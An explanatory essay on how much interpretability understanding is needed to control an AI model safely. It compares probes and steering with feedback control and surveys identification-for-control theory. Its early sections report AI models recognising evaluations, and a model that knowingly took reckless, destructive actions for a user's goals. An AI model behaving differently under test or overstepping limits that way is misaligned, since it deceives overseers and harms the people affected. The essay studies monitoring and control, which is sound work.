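# How much understanding of an AI model is needed to control it safely

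## The question, and the ideas needed to follow it

An AI model, such as those behind Claude and ChatGPT, is a neural network, which is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values. A training process sets these values. Programmers do not write the steps a model follows to answer a question, and for the most part nobody knows what those steps are. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to identify these steps by examining the numbers inside the network. So far, researchers can detect some of a model's internal features and alter a few of them, but most of the computation remains unexplained. Whether this is enough to control a model safely is an open question, which developers have to answer in practice each time they release a model.

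A good recent example is the release of Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 by the company Anthropic on November 9, 2026. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes them as the same underlying AI model, with strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards on the Fable version. Anthropic had audited the model's behaviour before the release. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10 for evaluation awareness, an AI model's internal recognition that it is in a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, cites the results from the system card, the document in which a developer describes its tests of a new AI model. Some 43% of transcripts scored 6 or higher, meaning that the internal readouts tied the recognition to a concrete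 choice, compared with 32% for the earlier Claude Opus 5.

So the developer can detect the feature, and it can also act on features of this kind. In Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model from April 2026, Anthropic measured evaluation awareness that the model did not put into words and inhibited the model's internal representations of it. But cheema objects that the company gave little or no estimate of the direction or size of the awareness's effect on Mythos 5.2's behaviour. No one, including Anthropic, has an account of everything else the network computes. Developers make release decisions with this partial understanding. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic judged the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (roughly, an AI model acting on aims its developers did not intend) to be low.

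Engineers in older fields have seldom waited to understand a system fully before trying to control it. In the 1990s, control engineers developed identification for control, the practice of fitting a description of a machine so that it is accurate mainly where errors would spoil the controlled result. The same approach might work for AI, but no published experiment appears to have tested this directly, and interpretability researchers disagree about how much understanding to aim for. "Control" here means keeping behaviour within a stated goal, not dictating every output.

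### What a neural network computes

Nearly all current AI assistants are transformers, a type of neural network that works on text in small pieces called tokens. The network first swaps each token for a vector, meaning a list of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, and each layer contains two kinds of block. An attention block brings in information from other positions in the text. A feed-forward block transforms the vector at each position separately. Neither block overwrites the vector; both add to it. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, write one layer's work, leaving out a rescaling step, as

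new vector = x + attention(x) + feedforward(x + attention(x)),

where x is the vector that enters the layer. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. After the last layer, the network converts the final vector into a score for every possible next token.

Training sets the values of a network's weights, which stay fixed while the network runs. Activations are the numbers the network computes from each input, so they differ from one input to the next. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes activations for lay readers as the long lists of numbers between the words that go in and the words that come out.

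Anyone who has a model's weights can print all of them, and every activation too, but it is hard to know what they mean. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers design only the training process, and the network learns its capabilities from there. Training adjusts weights to improve the output and doesn't reward legibility, whereas a programmer names variables and splits work into functions because another person will have to read the code. One of the paper's examples is modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, on which 9 plus 5 makes 2. A person might do it with simple carries. A small transformer learned a strategy built on Fourier transforms, which break signals into waves, and researchers understood this only in retrospect.

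The network's parts do not each correspond to one idea either. A neuron is a single number inside a block, and many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond strongly to several concepts that a person would consider unrelated. Early researchers had hoped that each neuron would stand for one thing. Attention heads, the parallel units inside an attention block, have the same problem. A popular explanation is superposition, the idea that a network stores more features than it has dimensions by letting them share neurons. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) treat this as a hypothesis in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, because polysemantic neurons can also arise in networks with enough neurons to give each feature its own.

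### Reading and changing activations

If single neurons are the wrong unit, a better one may be a direction: a fixed pattern across many activations at once, whose strength can rise and fall. A toy case with three activations is enough to see how this works. (Real vectors have thousands.) Suppose that at some layer the activation vector is

h = (1.2, 1, 1.6)

and that researchers have found a direction for "this is a test",

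v = (0.6, 0, 0.8).

We measure the feature's strength with the dot product, multiplying h and v entry by entry and adding the results. This gives 1.2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0 + 1.6 × 0.8 = 2. Adding a multiple of v to h strengthens the feature. For example, adding 3v gives (3, 1, 4), which has strength 5. Subtracting 2v from the original h removes the feature, leaving (0, 1, 0), which has strength 0.

A probe is a simple classifier that reads a feature from a network's activations. Researchers train it on activations with known labels, such as those from transcripts of tests and of ordinary use, to find weights that separate the two. With v as its weights and a threshold of 1.5, the probe in the toy case would classify the feature as present. A good score shows that the information is in the activations, but not that the network uses it. Barez and colleagues stress that activations can carry information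 left over from earlier processing that no later layer uses.

Steering adds a direction to the model's activations, or subtracts one, while the network runs, without changing the weights. A common way to find a steering direction is to average the activations from examples of a wanted behaviour, average those from examples of the unwanted one, and take the difference. If steering along that direction reliably changes the model's behaviour, researchers have causal evidence that a probe alone cannot provide.

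Unlike both of these methods, a sparse autoencoder doesn't need anyone to name the concept first. It is a second, smaller network that learns a large dictionary of directions and rebuilds each activation vector from a handful of them. Training penalises it for rebuilding the vector inaccurately and for using too many directions at once. If its dictionary held v and also u = (0, 1, 0), it could describe h as "2 of v, 1 of u, and nothing else". People or other AI models then look at the texts that activate each direction most and guess at a label. Zhang and colleagues compare the tool to a microscope. Its results depend heavily on tuning, though, and some of the features it extracts may play no causal role.

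The toy case also shows why superposition matters for safety. Three dimensions have room for only three directions at right angles to each other. Suppose the network adds another feature along (0, 0.6, 0.8). Removing v reduces this feature's reading on h from 1.88 to 0.6, a loss of about two-thirds. This is called an off-target effect, a change that the intervention was not meant to cause. In networks with thousands of dimensions, feature directions can be much closer to perpendicular, so the overlaps are smaller, but there are many more features to overlap with.

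All of this assumes that concepts correspond to straight directions. Barez and colleagues find good support for a weak version of that assumption, that some concepts do, and substantial evidence against the strong version, that all do.

### Feedback, and two kinds of model

A heating system illustrates most of the vocabulary of control engineering. The building is the plant, which IEEE's *Closed Loop Systems* defines as the physical process under control. The controller is whatever switches the boiler on and off. EPFL, the Swiss technical university, contrasts a timer, which runs the boiler for a set period whatever the building's temperature, with a thermostat, which compares the actual temperature with the desired one and responds to the difference. A Pearson textbook calls the timer's method open-loop control, because the controller does not use a measurement of the output, and the thermostat's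 method closed-loop or feedback control.

AI developers and control engineers use the word "model" differently. AI developers mean the trained network itself, whose behaviour has to stay safe, while control engineers mean a description, usually much simplified, of the system being controlled, which they use to design a controller. Below, "AI model" always means the network, which corresponds to what control engineers call the plant, the system being controlled. "Design model" means the engineer's simplified description.

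*Feedback control systems*, a set of Stanford lecture slides, gives an example with a one-line design model. An electric heater warms a metal plate. The engineer assumes that the room is at 70°F, that each watt raises the plate's temperature by one degree and that no stray heat reaches the plate. To hold the plate at 150°F, the open-loop controller therefore sets the heater to 80 watts. This works perfectly if the assumptions are right. But the plate ends up 5 degrees too cold if the room is really at 65°F, or 8 degrees too cold if each watt raises its temperature by only 0.9 of a degree.

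Adding a thermometer makes it possible to adjust the power by k watts for every degree the plate is off target, raising it when the plate is too cold and lowering it when the plate is too hot. This divides the open-loop error by 1 + ak, where a is the true number of degrees per watt. With k at 10, the 8-degree error shrinks to 0.8, even though the design model is no more accurate than before. Feedback like this is a large part of why engineers can get by with crude descriptions of complicated things.

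The drawback is that the controller now depends on the thermometer being accurate. If the thermometer reads 5 degrees low and the design model is otherwise correct, the controller will hold the plate about 4.5 degrees too hot, whereas the open-loop version would have held it at the right temperature.

Both arrangements have counterparts in AI. Adding the same steering vector to every input is open-loop control. A system that reads a probe, and steers or blocks the output only when the reading crosses a threshold, is closed-loop control, with the probe as its thermometer. The analogy is limited because temperature is one number that a cheap instrument measures directly, and nobody has such an instrument for "behaving safely". A probe measures something that went along with unsafe behaviour in the examples its makers happened to collect.

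### A ladder of understanding

Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network's decisions as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve other practical goals. Predicting behaviour on arbitrary inputs would take a great deal of understanding, while some practical goals may need very little. It therefore helps to divide understanding into five levels, each of which supports a stronger claim than the one before.

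1. Predicting behaviour from tests. The developer runs the AI model on many inputs and expects more of the same after release. This needs no knowledge of the internals. But two networks can give identical answers on every test and compute them in quite different ways, so that they part company on an input nobody tried. Tests can also show that a capability is present, and cannot prove that it is absent.

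2. Detecting an internal feature. A probe or similar tool picks out a state that goes with the behaviour. Anthropic reached this rung with Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026. Its interpretability analyses indicated that the AI model, when it took reckless or destructive actions in service of a user's goals, was aware that those actions were transgressive. That finding alone leaves open whether removing the awareness would make the actions rarer, more frequent or neither. The 43% figure for Mythos 5.2 sits a little higher, since a judge connected the awareness to particular choices, but the judge did so by assessing readouts and not by changing the feature to see what happened.

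3. Knowing that changing the feature changes the behaviour. Here researchers intervene, and they can put numbers on the result. Suppose an AI model refuses 90% of harmful requests, and 18% once researchers remove a certain direction. The necessity score that Barez and colleagues set out is the share of the behaviour lost, 1 − 18/90, or 0.8. If the same removal lowers the AI model's accuracy in mathematics from 80% to 72%, then 72 of the 80 percentage points of total change fell on refusal. That makes specificity 0.9, with mathematics as the only comparison. A low necessity score is harder to interpret, because networks often have backup routes that keep a behaviour going when one route is cut.

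4. Knowing the mechanism. Researchers can trace how the parts of the network produce the behaviour, typically as a circuit, a map of the components involved and the information that flows between them. A demanding test is sufficiency: replace the activations everywhere outside the circuit with neutral reference values and see whether the behaviour survives. Even a validated mechanism does not guarantee reliable control, and most current methods explain the choice of a single token, not a long course of action.

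5. Knowing that nothing else matters. The developer can rule out that some other part of the network, on some input, will push behaviour outside the goal. Researchers do have measures of completeness, such as the share of inputs on which the known components make a real difference. These cover the inputs that somebody tried, whereas the claim is about all the others as well.

Developers already make probabilistic claims that belong on the top rung. In its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic claims that unknown severe pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely" in the AI models covered. The company bases this on its experience with earlier AI models and with deliberately adversarial training processes, an examination of the training it actually used, and its alignment assessment. None of these is a full account of the models' computation. The company lists as a limitation that evaluation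 awareness may be more prevalent than it believes, which would weaken any part of the case that relies on tests.

The rungs need not be climbed in order. The engineer with the heated plate knows almost nothing about how heat moves through metal and so can't explain the mechanism, but can still say with some confidence that only room temperature, heater power and stray heat matter for the goal. That confidence comes from physics and long experience with plates. It is an open question whether anything could provide similar confidence for AI models. If something could, a developer who knows a few causal features could show that the rest of the network matters too little to prevent the goal from being met, without first working out what the rest does.

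## How engineers build a model that is accurate only where it matters

From about 1965 to the late 1980s, engineers usually designed a controller for a complicated plant in two separate steps. The first was system identification, in which they recorded the plant's inputs and outputs and fitted the most accurate design model they could. They then designed a controller as though the design model were the plant, an assumption called certainty equivalence. In *Identification for Control* (2005), Michel Gevers, a Belgian control theorist who did much to change this practice, describes it as the prevailing habit of the time.

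Certainty equivalence is reasonable when the design model is very good, and it had many successes in aerospace, where engineers can derive accurate models from physics. For chemical plants, measurement is often the only way to get a usable design model, and the result is always an approximation.

In the 1980s other researchers developed robust control, which takes imperfect design models into account. The engineer designs a controller to work on every system in an uncertainty set, the range of systems the real plant might be. But the theory started from a known uncertainty set, and identification researchers had few ways to work one out from data. Gevers complained in a 1991 lecture, which he quotes in *A Decade of Progress in Iterative Process Control Design* (2001), that until recently the two communities seemingly "had not been talking much to each other".

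Once they did talk, the aim of identification changed. Identification for control is based on the idea that an exact model would be best for every purpose, but the errors in an approximate model matter more for some uses than for others. Robert Skelton had made a large part of this argument in a 1989 paper on model errors. Schrama argued in 1992 that the model had to be fitted in rounds, and several other groups independently reached similar conclusions. Gevers cites an estimate that about 1,500 papers on identification for control appeared in the twelve years after his lecture.

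Fitting a design model with the controller in mind can make the model much simpler. Gevers, in *Modelling, Identification and Control*, gives the example of a Philips compact disc player, in which one magnet and coil moves an arm across the disc and another moves a lens to keep the laser in focus. A conventional design model of this mechanism would be of about order 150, meaning it would track about 150 internal quantities. A controller is usually about as complex as the model it is designed from, and a controller of order 150 would have been practically useless. De Callafon and colleagues fitted a model with the controller in mind, using 2,000 samples. Their model was of order 16 and led to excellent control.

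### A wrong design model that works

Gevers adapts an example from Skelton to show how wrong a design model can be and still do its job. It is easiest to picture as another heated plate, with temperatures measured in degrees above the room. Suppose the plate has the transfer function

G0 = 1/(s + 1).

A transfer function gives the ratio of output to input at each frequency. The symbol s stands for the frequency. It is zero for a constant input and imaginary for a steady oscillation, and its magnitude grows as the input varies faster. When the input is constant, G0 is 1, so an input of one watt makes the plate settle one degree above room temperature.

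Now suppose the engineer uses the design model

Ĝ = 1/s.

This is infinite at s = 0. It describes a plate that never loses heat, so even one watt would make the temperature climb forever. Gevers says any engineer would reject it.

Next, add feedback as on the earlier plate, with K watts for every degree of error. This turns a plant G into a loop with the transfer function KG/(1 + KG), which relates the actual temperature to the target. The two loops are

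achieved loop, with the real plate: K/(s + 1 + K)

designed loop, with the design model: K/(s + K).

If K is 100 and the target is constant, the achieved loop has a gain of 100/101, or 0.990, and the designed loop has a gain of 1.000. For a target of 80 degrees, the design model predicts 80 and the plate reaches 79.2. The two loops also respond at almost the same speed. If K is 1, the achieved loop's gain drops to 0.5 while the designed loop's stays at 1, so the plate settles at 40 degrees and the design model still predicts 80.

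What the design model leaves out is a heat leak of one watt per degree. That is negligible beside a correction of 100 watts per degree, but it is as large as a correction of one watt per degree. So an engineer cannot tell whether 1/s is good enough by comparing it with the plate alone. The answer depends on the controller as well. (The reverse also happens: a design model that fits the plant almost perfectly without feedback can fail badly under a demanding controller.)

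### Where the errors count

A short piece of algebra makes this general. Let C be the controller, which in the example was just the number K. The engineer wants the achieved loop to behave like the designed one, so the quantity to keep small is

G0C/(1 + G0C) − ĜC/(1 + ĜC).

Over a common denominator, the numerator is G0C(1 + ĜC) − ĜC(1 + G0C). The terms containing both G0 and Ĝ cancel, leaving (G0 − Ĝ)C. Therefore

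achieved loop − designed loop = (G0 − Ĝ) · C · S0 · Ŝ,

where S0 = 1/(1 + G0C) and Ŝ = 1/(1 + ĜC).

The first factor, G0 − Ĝ, is the error in the design model, and it is the only factor that ordinary identification is designed to reduce. The controller, C, is a factor because it acts on that error and can amplify it. S0 is the sensitivity of the real loop, the fraction of a disturbance that remains after feedback has acted. For the earlier heated plate, it was 1/(1 + ak). Ŝ is the sensitivity an engineer would calculate from the design model.

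In Skelton's example, the error G0 − Ĝ is −1/(s(s + 1)), which is infinite for a constant input (s = 0), but Ŝ is s/(s + K), which is zero there. The product of all four factors is −K/((s + 1 + K)(s + K)), which equals −1/(1 + K) at s = 0. That is about −0.01 for K = 100 and −0.5 for K = 1, matching the differences between the loops above. With K = 100, the infinite error does almost no harm because feedback is strong at that frequency.

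The identity also shows where errors do the most harm. Dividing and multiplying by G0 turns the difference between the loops into the relative error in the design model, (G0 − Ĝ)/G0, times the achieved loop, times Ŝ. Ŝ is close to 0 at low frequencies, where the controller acts strongly, and the achieved loop is close to 0 at high frequencies, where the controller has little effect. Both are sizeable only in between, around the crossover frequency, where the combined gain of the plant and controller falls to 1.

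For a simple loop like the one designed above, the two factors multiply to 0.5 at crossover and to about 0.1 at frequencies ten times higher or lower. A 10% error in the design model shifts the loop by 5% at crossover, but by only about 1% at those other frequencies. The contrast is sharper in a loop that is close to instability. Engineers measure that closeness by the phase margin, which is how much extra delay, expressed as an angle, would make the loop unstable. With a phase margin of 30 degrees, the product at crossover is about 3.7, and the same 10% error shifts the loop by 37%.

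Gevers therefore asks for a design model that is very accurate around crossover, and adds that its error for constant inputs "can be huge". Similarly, Lennart Ljung, an engineer whose textbook laid some of the foundations of the field, writes in his lecture slides *Identification, Model Validation and Control* that models "may be bad, but need to be reliable in certain frequency regions".

An extreme case comes from helicopters, where rotor vibration tires the pilot. A set of slides titled *Identification for Control*, like Gevers's survey, describes a controller that reads an accelerometer near the pilot and drives dampers to counter the vibration. Because the vibration stays within 5% of 17 Hz, the designers measured the airframe's response at 21 frequencies around that value. They then fitted a simple design model, giving the most weight to the range from 15 to 20 Hz and disregarding low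 frequencies.

But they did know a good deal about what they left out. They knew that the airframe was stable without any controller, that the vibration frequency changed only slightly in flight, and that there was a resonance near 40 Hz. Leaving the resonance out of the design model was safe because the designers knew roughly what its frequency was and could keep the controller's gain very low there. The controller would then hardly react to anything the airframe did at that frequency.

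### Designing an experiment for a controller that does not exist yet

To get a design model with its errors in the right places, the engineer has to choose the right experiment. Fitting normally means minimising the average squared prediction error, and with plenty of data this has a known effect. If a controller C_id is running while the engineer collects the data, and noise is left aside, the fitted design model is the one that minimises the sum over all frequencies of

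|G0 − Ĝ|² · |C_id · S0|² · |D|² · Φ.

Here Φ is the power of the target signal at each frequency, and D is a filter that the engineer applies to the data before fitting. Both are free choices. The square of the identity in the last section is

|G0 − Ĝ|² · |C · S0|² · |Ŝ|².

The two expressions match if the experiment uses the same controller the engineer will finally use, and if the engineer picks the filter and target signal to reproduce |Ŝ|². The fitting then minimises exactly the error that matters for control. The engineer doesn't need to reproduce the factor S0, which depends on the unknown plant, because data from a real feedback loop is already weighted by that factor.

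Industry welcomed this result. Most specialists had believed that a valid identification experiment required opening the loop, which means switching off the feedback and feeding in test signals. Process engineers had never liked doing this to a working plant, and their computers were already collecting thousands of measurements from running loops.

The recipe is circular. The right experiment uses the final controller, but the engineer designs that controller from the design model, which comes from the experiment. Ŝ has the same problem because it also depends on the design model.

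The usual remedy is to iterate. The engineer fits a first design model, designs a controller from it, runs the plant under that controller, fits a second design model to the new data, and so on. Each controller stays fixed while the engineer collects a batch of data. This makes the system's behaviour much easier to analyse than in adaptive control, an older method that changes the controller at every sampling instant.

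In 1995 Hjalmarsson, Gunnarsson and Gevers showed that these steps do not, in general, lead to the best controller that the chosen class of design models can provide. This is because each fit treats the controller as fixed, although changing the design model also changes the controller, and therefore the data.

An invented example with one adjustable number shows what can go wrong. Let x be the parameter of the design model and c the setting of the controller, and suppose that the design rule is c = x. Let the discrepancy between the achieved and designed loops be

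(x − c/2 − 1)² + c².

Fitting can remove the error in the first part, but no design model this simple can remove the error in the second, which grows as the controller becomes more aggressive. Starting from c = 0, the best fit is x = 1. If each fitted x becomes the next c, the best fit moves to 1.5, then 1.75, and approaches 2. Each fit is the best possible for its data, yet the discrepancy under each new controller rises from 1.25 to 2.3 to 3.1, and approaches 4. Setting c = x from the start and minimising the whole expression gives x = 0.4 and a discrepancy of 0.8.

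Ljung's general analysis shows that the iterations settle where changing the design model alone brings no improvement, while the best result lies where changing the design model and controller together brings none. The two points generally coincide only if the design model is already right. He concludes that the design model has to be good for the iterations to be meaningful, which makes starting with a crude one less appealing.

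The method worked better in practice than the theory suggests. Gevers reports that most of the improvement came within the first few rounds, and that the method typically diverged only when engineers continued past them. Engineers began applying it within months of the first theoretical papers, including at a sugar cane crushing mill. Because a new controller might still make the plant unstable, researchers also developed checks to run before switching it on. Most of these limit how much each controller may differ from the previous one.

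The failure to converge also led Hjalmarsson and colleagues to iterative feedback tuning, a method that uses no design model. The engineer records the loop in normal operation, then runs a special experiment that feeds the recorded output back in at the point where the target enters. The engineer can use the responses to estimate which way to adjust each controller setting. The chemical company Solvay used this method on controllers that were already running. On one distillation column, six rounds reduced the temperature control error by 70%. The measured value of the criterion that the tuning minimizes rose from 0.80 to 1.00 during an abnormal disturbance, then fell to 0.14.

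So engineers can improve a controller while knowing only how the plant behaves in trials. But every controller they try has to keep the plant stable, and they have to be able to tolerate some bad trials. They also need a measurable quantity to minimize that captures what they want, and temperature error does this well.

### What closed-loop data are worth

The work described so far was about choosing one good design model. In the second half of the 1990s, the focus moved to the uncertainty set around that model. A robust controller has to work on every system in the set, so a large set forces the engineer to be cautious. The set's shape matters too, because even a set that is narrow overall may extend in the direction that limits performance, while extra width is harmless in directions that don't affect the controller.

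Gevers illustrates this with a simulation. The plant's output at each step is

Each output is 1.4 × the last output − 0.45 × the output before that + the last input + 0.25 × the input before that + random noise.

The controller multiplies the output by a gain and feeds it back with the sign reversed. The loop is stable for any positive gain below 2.2. The simulated engineer doesn't know this limit and has to find the highest safe gain from 1,000 samples of data. The engineer uses the samples to compute an uncertainty set that contains the true plant with 95% probability, then picks the largest gain that stabilises every system in the set.

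Gevers ran this 100 times with data from an open-loop experiment and 100 times with data from a closed loop with a gain of 1. Both experiments made the output vary by the same amount. The average safe gain was 1.36 with open-loop data, or 62% of the available gain, and 2.04 with closed-loop data, or 93%. The results also varied less between runs with closed-loop data (a variance of 0.02, against 0.12). The engineer knew the correct form of the plant's equation and had the same number of samples in both cases, so the difference came entirely from the conditions of the experiment.

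Part of the explanation is that feedback holds the output steady, so the engineer can push the input much harder before the output varies too much. The input's variance, calculated from Gevers's figures, was about 65 in the closed-loop experiment and 1 in the open-loop experiment. This comparison is fair if the aim is to avoid disturbing the plant's product, but not if the limit is on the input. Ljung shows that when input power is limited, an open-loop experiment is best for minimising a given weighted error.

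If the analogy with AI models holds here, measuring the network with monitors and steering switched on could be more useful for designing safeguards than measuring it without them.

Engineers also began to ask how little identification would be enough. Gevers cites an estimate that developing the model accounts for 75% of the cost of an advanced control project. In "least costly identification", he and his colleagues looked for the cheapest experiment that would make the uncertainty set just small enough for the controller to meet its specification. The usual problem had been to make the set as small as possible on a given budget. Their approach requires a specification stated in advance and some agreement about what makes an uncertainty set good for control, on which Gevers found no clear consensus in 2005.

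Ljung was more cautious about making do with a simple model. He thought it perfectly fine to design a controller from one, but saw no reason to go without a fuller, validated model when engineers could get one. The fuller model can show how much robustness the simple one needs. He also pointed out that engineers can often move a simple model's errors to harmless frequencies by filtering their existing data differently. They need a new experiment only to reduce errors caused by noise, and even then they have no reason to discard the old data.

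The basic idea is still in use. *Smart Predict-Then-Control* (2025) starts from the premise that the best predictor and the best model for control generally differ. Its method refines a design model fitted for prediction, based on the control actions the model leads to. *Control-Oriented System Identification* (2025), a survey, also includes control-oriented properties among the tests an identified model should pass.

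### Stabilising a plant that the data cannot identify

Identification for control still produces a design model, even if a crude one. Van Waarde, Eising and colleagues (2019) asked in *Data informativity* whether data could be good enough to design a controller yet too poor to identify the system being controlled. They consider every system that could have produced the data. The data are informative for a goal if a single controller achieves that goal on all of these systems, however many there are.

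Requiring a single controller matters because two plants can each be easy to stabilise and still have no stabilising controller in common. Suppose the plant multiplies its state by an unknown number a at each step and adds the input, and the only measurement starts from a state of zero, which reveals nothing about a. The controller sets the input to K times the state. To stabilise the plant, K must be between −2 and 0 if a is 1, and between 0 and 2 if a is −1. No value of K stabilises both plants, and the engineer cannot tell from the data which one is real.

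In another of their examples the data do suffice. The plant has two state variables, p and q, and one input, u:

next p = 1.5p + u

next q = p + 0.5q.

Without control, p grows by half at every step. The engineer doesn't know these equations and sees only two steps. The state starts at (1, 0). An input of −1 moves it to (0.5, 1), and a second input of −1 moves it to (−0.25, 1). A linear system of this size has six unknown coefficients, but two steps provide only four equations, so infinitely many systems fit the data.

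Yet the rule u = −p − 0.5q stabilises every one of them. To see why, apply the rule to the two states from which the plant moved, (1, 0) and (0.5, 1). It gives −1 both times, which is exactly the input that the plant received. The recording therefore already shows what the plant does under this rule from two different states. Since the plant is linear and any other state is a weighted sum of those two, its behaviour under the rule is settled everywhere:

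next p = 0.5p − 0.5q

next q = p + 0.5q.

Disturbances in this system shrink to about 87% of their previous size at each step. The engineer still doesn't know how the plant would respond to other inputs, but never needs to use them.

Stabilising a plant can take less information than finding the best way to run it, or than certifying that an uncontrolled system is already stable. The rule above is the only one of its kind that such limited data can guarantee, so the engineer cannot choose a better one. Finding the controller that minimises a combined measure of deviations and control effort over time is a classic problem called linear quadratic regulation. Van Waarde and colleagues prove that solving it from data requires enough data to identify the plant completely, except in a degenerate case where the best action is to do nothing. Complete identification is also necessary to confirm from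 data that a system without inputs is stable.

A later review, *The informativity approach to data-driven analysis and control* (2023), observes that this kind of design is naturally a robust control problem, in which the uncertainty set contains every system consistent with the data. The 2019 results assume noise-free measurements and a linear plant. AI models fit the first assumption unusually well because researchers can record every activation exactly. But they are far from linear, and without linearity, engineers can't infer how a system behaves in all other states from two observed ones.

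### Predicting only what affects value

A similar idea appeared in AI research, in reinforcement learning, where a program called an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward. Some agents learn a design model of their environment and use it to plan. Developers usually train this model to predict what happens next as accurately as possible. *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2020) argues that the training should instead depend on what the planning will use.

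Planning of this kind works with policies, which are rules for choosing actions, and value functions, which assign each state an estimate of future reward. The basic step, called a Bellman update, computes a new value for a state:

new value = average of (reward + γ × value of the next state),

where the policy determines the actions to average over and γ is a number below 1 that discounts later rewards. Two models are value equivalent, for a given set of policies and value functions, if they produce the same updates for all of them.

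For example, suppose an action gives a reward of 1 and leads to room X or room Y with equal probability. Both rooms have a value of 5, and γ is 0.9, so the updated value is 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5. A design model in which the action always leads to room X also gives 5.5, even though it predicts the wrong room half the time. But suppose the planner also has to use a second value function, under which room X is still worth 5 and room Y is worth 1. The correct update is then 3.7, while the design model still gives 5.5.

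Grimm and colleagues prove that this holds generally. Each new policy or value function can only shrink the set of adequate models, and if the planner must handle all policies and value functions, only an exact model is left. They also bound how fast the set shrinks. An environment with 10 states and 2 actions has 180 free numbers in its table of transition probabilities. If the planner can use any policy, requiring correct updates for 5 independent value functions leaves at most 100 of those numbers free, and requiring them for 10 leaves none.

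They tested the principle on three small tasks: finding a way through four rooms, catching a falling object and balancing a pole on a cart. For each task they gathered data with random actions, trained two design models of the same limited size, one for value equivalence and one for ordinary predictive accuracy, and let an agent plan with each. The value-equivalent models led to better results, and on the first two tasks their advantage was greatest when the models had to be smallest. A small model trained to predict everything uses some of its limited capacity on details that don't affect the plan.

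The best-known system of this kind is MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned to play Go, chess and Atari games. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), MuZero's training loss includes only the predicted rewards, values and policies, with no direct target for how the environment moves from one state to the next. Grimm and colleagues suggest that MuZero may perform so well because it trains on many policies and many functions, enough to cover roughly what planning requires.

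This result is closer to modern AI than the CD player or the helicopter. It shows that a learned design model can leave out a great deal and still support good decisions, as long as its makers know which decisions it has to support. But the design model here describes the agent's environment, and the agent is the controller, so the result doesn't show that a partial account of a neural network is enough to control the network. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, 2023) reports experiments in which MuZero's learned model was poor at evaluating policies that were absent from its training, which limited how much further planning could improve the agent's play. MuZero partly avoids the problem because its search favours the actions that its current policy already prefers, and the design model is more accurate for those actions.

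## What a controller cannot afford to leave out

Every design model described so far leaves something out, and a dangerous omission may not show up until the controller is running.

Åström and Murray (2008), in *Robust Performance*, a chapter of their feedback textbook, distinguish two ways a design model can be wrong. In the easier case, the model has the right form but some of its numbers are off. Their example is a cruise controller designed for a 1,600 kg car travelling at 25 m/s in fourth gear. They simulate it on a 3-degree hill with masses up to 2,000 kg, three different gears and speeds from 10 to 40 m/s. The same fixed controller works in all these cases. The largest speed error ranges from 0.2 to 0.6 m/s, and the speed settles in about 15 seconds.

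The harder case is unmodelled dynamics, meaning behaviour of the plant that the design model leaves out. It is harder because an engineer can't try out different values for a quantity that isn't in the equations. The cruise controller's design model, for instance, leaves out combustion and the small delays in the engine's electronics.

### Plants that look alike until the loop is closed

The textbook's best illustration uses three plants:

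A = 100/(s + 1)

B = 100/(s − 1)

C = 100/((s + 1)(0.025s + 1)²).

Suppose A is the design model, and the real plant is B or C. Without feedback, a constant input of 1 makes A settle at 100, while B grows exponentially. After two seconds, A has reached 86 and B has reached 639.

Now add unit feedback, so that the input is simply the target minus the output. Dividing each plant by one plus itself gives

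A with feedback: 100/(s + 101)

B with feedback: 100/(s + 99).

A settles at 0.990 of the target and B at 1.010, both within a few hundredths of a second. As in Skelton's example, strong feedback has nearly cancelled the effect of a very large error.

C is the same as A except for two extra lags of 0.025 seconds each, such as a slightly slow sensor or motor might add. Under unit feedback C is unstable, but without feedback its response to a constant input never differs from A's by more than 4.5% of the final value. JuliaControl's *When are two systems similar?*, a software tutorial that reworks the example, adds measurement noise and concludes it would be very difficult to tell from such data which plant produced them.

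The test for this is short. A loop is unstable if 1 + plant × controller equals zero for some s with a positive real part, because each such s corresponds to a disturbance that grows by itself. For C, the equation is (s + 1)(0.025s + 1)² + 100 = 0. Multiplying it out, and then multiplying everything by 1,600 to clear the decimals, gives

s³ + 81s² + 1,680s + 161,600 = 0.

For a cubic like this, with positive coefficients, the loop is stable only if the product of the two middle coefficients is greater than the last one (the Routh–Hurwitz criterion). Here the product is 81 × 1,680 = 136,080, which is less than the last coefficient, so the output swings back and forth about seven times a second, and the swings double in size roughly every half second.

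The physical reason is that, at about 41 radians per second, C's lags delay its response by half a cycle, so each correction arrives just as the error has changed sign and pushes the wrong way. The error would still die out if the signal shrank on each trip around the loop, but with unit feedback it grows by a factor of 1.19. According to JuliaControl, lowering the feedback gain from 1 to 0.2 is enough to stabilise the loop, since the factor then drops to 0.24.

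So A is a usable design model of C if the controller is gentle. *When is a model good for control design?* (Blondel, Gevers and Bitmead, 1997) states the minimum requirement, which is that at least one controller can stabilise both the design model and the plant.

Engineers also have the Vinnicombe metric, a measure of distance suited to feedback that runs from 0 for identical plants to 1. By this measure, A and B are only 0.02 apart. For A and C, JuliaControl computes 0.89 (the textbook prints 0.98), far above the limit of 1/3 that Vinnicombe recommended.

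### How much error a loop can stand

Calculating that distance requires a formula for the real plant, which the engineer usually doesn't have. The small-gain test gets by with less. Let δ be the relative error in the design model, (true plant − design model)/design model, and let T be the closed-loop gain, the ratio of output to target in the designed loop. If the designed loop is stable and the error contains no instability of its own, then the real loop is stable whenever

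|δ| × |T| < 1 at every frequency.

We can see why by treating the error as a separate box inside the loop. The box multiplies a signal by δ, and the rest of the loop applies a gain of T. If every round trip makes the signal smaller, no disturbance can build up.

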